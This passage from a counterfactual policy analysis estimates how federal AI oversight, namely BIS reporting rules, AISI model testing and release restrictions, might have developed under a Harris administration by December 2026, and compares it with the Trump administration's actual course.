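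Trump had promised to cancel the order behind the AI reporting rule. Public comments on that rule closed on 11 October, 25 days before the election. After Trump won, BIS officials had little reason to spend their last weeks on a rule he would probably drop. Finishing it could even have made a similar rule harder to issue later. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent rule by a simple majority if the president agrees, and the agency then needs a new law to issue a substantially similar one.

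BIS's failure to finish the AI rule is therefore good evidence that the rule was not among its highest priorities, but weak evidence that a Harris administration would have abandoned it. Under Harris, BIS would have faced no January deadline and no expected repeal, so it could have finished the rule at an ordinary pace. A reasonable guess is a 60 percent chance of a final rule by the end of 2025 and an 85 percent chance by December 2026. The final version might have been milder, perhaps requiring two reports a year instead of four, because trade groups had complained about the frequency.

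The cloud customer rules were less likely to be finished, with perhaps a 50 percent chance by December 2026. Commerce took three years after Trump's 2021 order to propose them and had still not finished them a year later. Their identity checks would have affected far more customers than the AI reporting rule, and the Diffusion Framework had already addressed part of the problem by restricting whom some foreign data centers could serve.

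Trump's attempt to replace the Framework shows how slowly even a rule with White House support can move. A Harris administration could also have spent a year arguing about details. Commerce had missed its August 2025 target for a proposal by the time Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework* came out. In February 2026, it sent the White House a final rule in the Framework's docket, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026). Two weeks later, Commerce withdrew what was apparently the same rule. The draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

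### What would have stood in the way

Harris could have vetoed an attempt by a hostile Congress to cancel the reporting rule. But the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress had to renew. Republicans who considered the reporting duty illegal could have refused to renew the Act unless the new version excluded such reports. Harris would then have had to either give up the AI reports or let the Act, which the Pentagon uses constantly, lapse.

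Congress also controlled the budget for the long list of tasks Biden had given AISI, including tests, guidance, benchmarks and annual reports. The Council on Foreign Relations wrote in January 2025 that AISI already needed strengthening. With a flat budget, AISI might have tested two or three models a year and had no staff left to study companies' quarterly answers.

Opponents could also have challenged a permanent rule in court, and it would have been harder to defend than the 2024 survey. The big developers might not have sued, since the work cost them little and they wanted good relations with officials. A trade association or a group like the Americans for Prosperity Foundation could have looked for a smaller company willing to sue. Even if BIS had lost, it could probably have gone back to sending occasional surveys.

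Industry influence would have mattered most for any requirement that delayed a release, because AI companies could accept confidential reports more easily than a government veto. Chatham House notes that civil-society groups had objected to the large number of business representatives on Biden's AI safety board, whose 22 members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. Raimondo had also said that her department was "not a regulator".

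Competition with China would also have made a veto less likely. Harris's policy book promised that the United States, "not China", would lead in AI. Chatham House expected that, under either candidate, "talk of safety may give way to talk of security". That shift might have helped the parts of Biden's program that protected model weights or tested models' hacking abilities, but it would have made officials more reluctant to hold up an American model while Chinese developers were catching up.

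### Three scenarios

The scenarios below differ in how much the government could have required or done by December 2026. Their probabilities are rough judgments based on the evidence above. If BIS had an 85 percent chance of finishing the reporting rule, and a finished rule had about a 90 percent chance of surviving the courts and Congress, a working rule had about a 77 percent chance.

| Scenario | Main addition by December 2026 | Rough probability |
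|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Regular notice of training plans, weight security and large clusters | 30% |
| Reporting with routine government testing | The same, plus federal tests of most leading models before release | 40% |
| Binding conditions on release | A standing legal power to delay a model or attach conditions to it | 5% |
| No working reporting rule | Surveys, voluntary tests or both | 25% |

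In the reporting-only scenario, BIS finishes the quarterly rule, but AISI stays small and some companies decline its tests. If the rule had taken effect in the second half of 2025, BIS would have received notices on up to five dates, from 15 October 2025 to 15 October 2026. The notices would not have covered Grok 3 and Grok 4, which xAI had already released. BIS would mainly have gained information about the next models from companies that had no testing agreement, and answers about how all the large developers protected their weights. The rule's advanced stage and the probable shortage of money for anything more ambitious both support this scenario.

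The scenario with routine testing is somewhat more likely because AISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, Biden had set deadlines for the work, and federal testing continued even under Trump. A Democratic administration would probably have done at least as much. By late 2026, the president would have received two annual reports from AISI, and the NSA and Energy Department would have had more than a year of practice with classified tests. Google and Microsoft might have signed testing agreements well before May 2026, when they actually did.

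xAI is the hardest company to predict in this scenario. Musk had backed Trump and might have refused voluntary tests by a Harris administration, though xAI would still have had to answer BIS's questions.

Binding conditions on release would almost certainly have needed a new law. Harris had called for AI safety legislation in 2023, but her campaign had not asked for the power to impose such conditions. Mythos might have led some Republicans to support a law in 2026, but Congress would have had only about eight months to pass one between the announcement of Mythos and December, most of them during an election campaign.

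A one-time intervention was possible in any of these scenarios. If a new model had alarmed a Harris administration, it could have used export controls to pull the model from the market, as the Trump administration did with Fable 5 in June 2026. It might have been more hesitant, because Republicans would have accused it of strangling the industry by shutting down an American product.

Continuing the Biden-era course would most likely have given the government more information and better tests, but no general power to stop a model's release. In 2026, the Trump administration had more practical influence over releases than a Harris administration would have had in the two most likely scenarios, unless Harris had also been willing to use export controls to influence them.

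### Whether events would have led to the same place

Some evidence suggests that the choice of president mattered less than what the models could do. In December 2025, Trump still called the 2023 order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Less than six months later, he signed the order on testing frontier models before release. In it, the White House still complained about "overly burdensome regulation" but also warned that advanced AI had introduced "new national security considerations". Kornbluh and Rodney (2026) had already described reports of a government review before release as a reversal of Trump's hands-off approach, and linked the reversal to growing public concern about AI.

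Mythos was the main event between the two orders. On this view, any president would have wanted government tests once a model became exceptionally good at hacking, and a Harris administration would have had much the same policy by late 2026. Chatham House's prediction about security, made before Trump won, supports this.

But the two parties still differed. Trump's 2026 order kept his preference for voluntary cooperation, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, and did not restore the reporting duty. Because of Mythos, Trump wanted to see finished models, which is a narrower aim than following their development from the start.

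Defenders of Biden's approach can also reply that it matters when a government builds its institutions. In June 2026, the Commerce Department pulled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the market before the classified hacking tests were due. If the NSA had been running such tests since early 2025, officials could have checked whether the Fable jailbreak gave attackers anything they could not get from GPT-5.5. They might then have left both models on the market, or had a much stronger case for removing them.

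This reply is fairly convincing about the government's competence in a crisis, but weaker if it depends on Biden's institutions working as planned. CAISI kept testing models throughout this period, and its experience did not prevent the confusion of June 2026. A Harris administration might also have had the right tests and ignored the results, or trusted them too much.

The harm from starting late depends on how quickly a danger develops. The Trump administration took about four months after the announcement of Mythos to produce a testing framework. That delay was tolerable because Anthropic disclosed the model's abilities and initially limited who could use it. The same delay could be disastrous with a model whose developer disclosed nothing, or one that improved substantially within weeks.

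A government that waits for a shock also tends to prepare for the danger that caused it. Trump's 2026 order covers hacking because Mythos was good at hacking. Biden's memorandum also called for classified tests for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, before any model had caused a public scare about them. If the next dangerous model is good at designing pathogens, the work the memorandum scheduled for 2025 would be more useful than the hacking tests of 2026. The value of that head start depends on how much of the biological work federal agencies completed anyway, which they have not made public.
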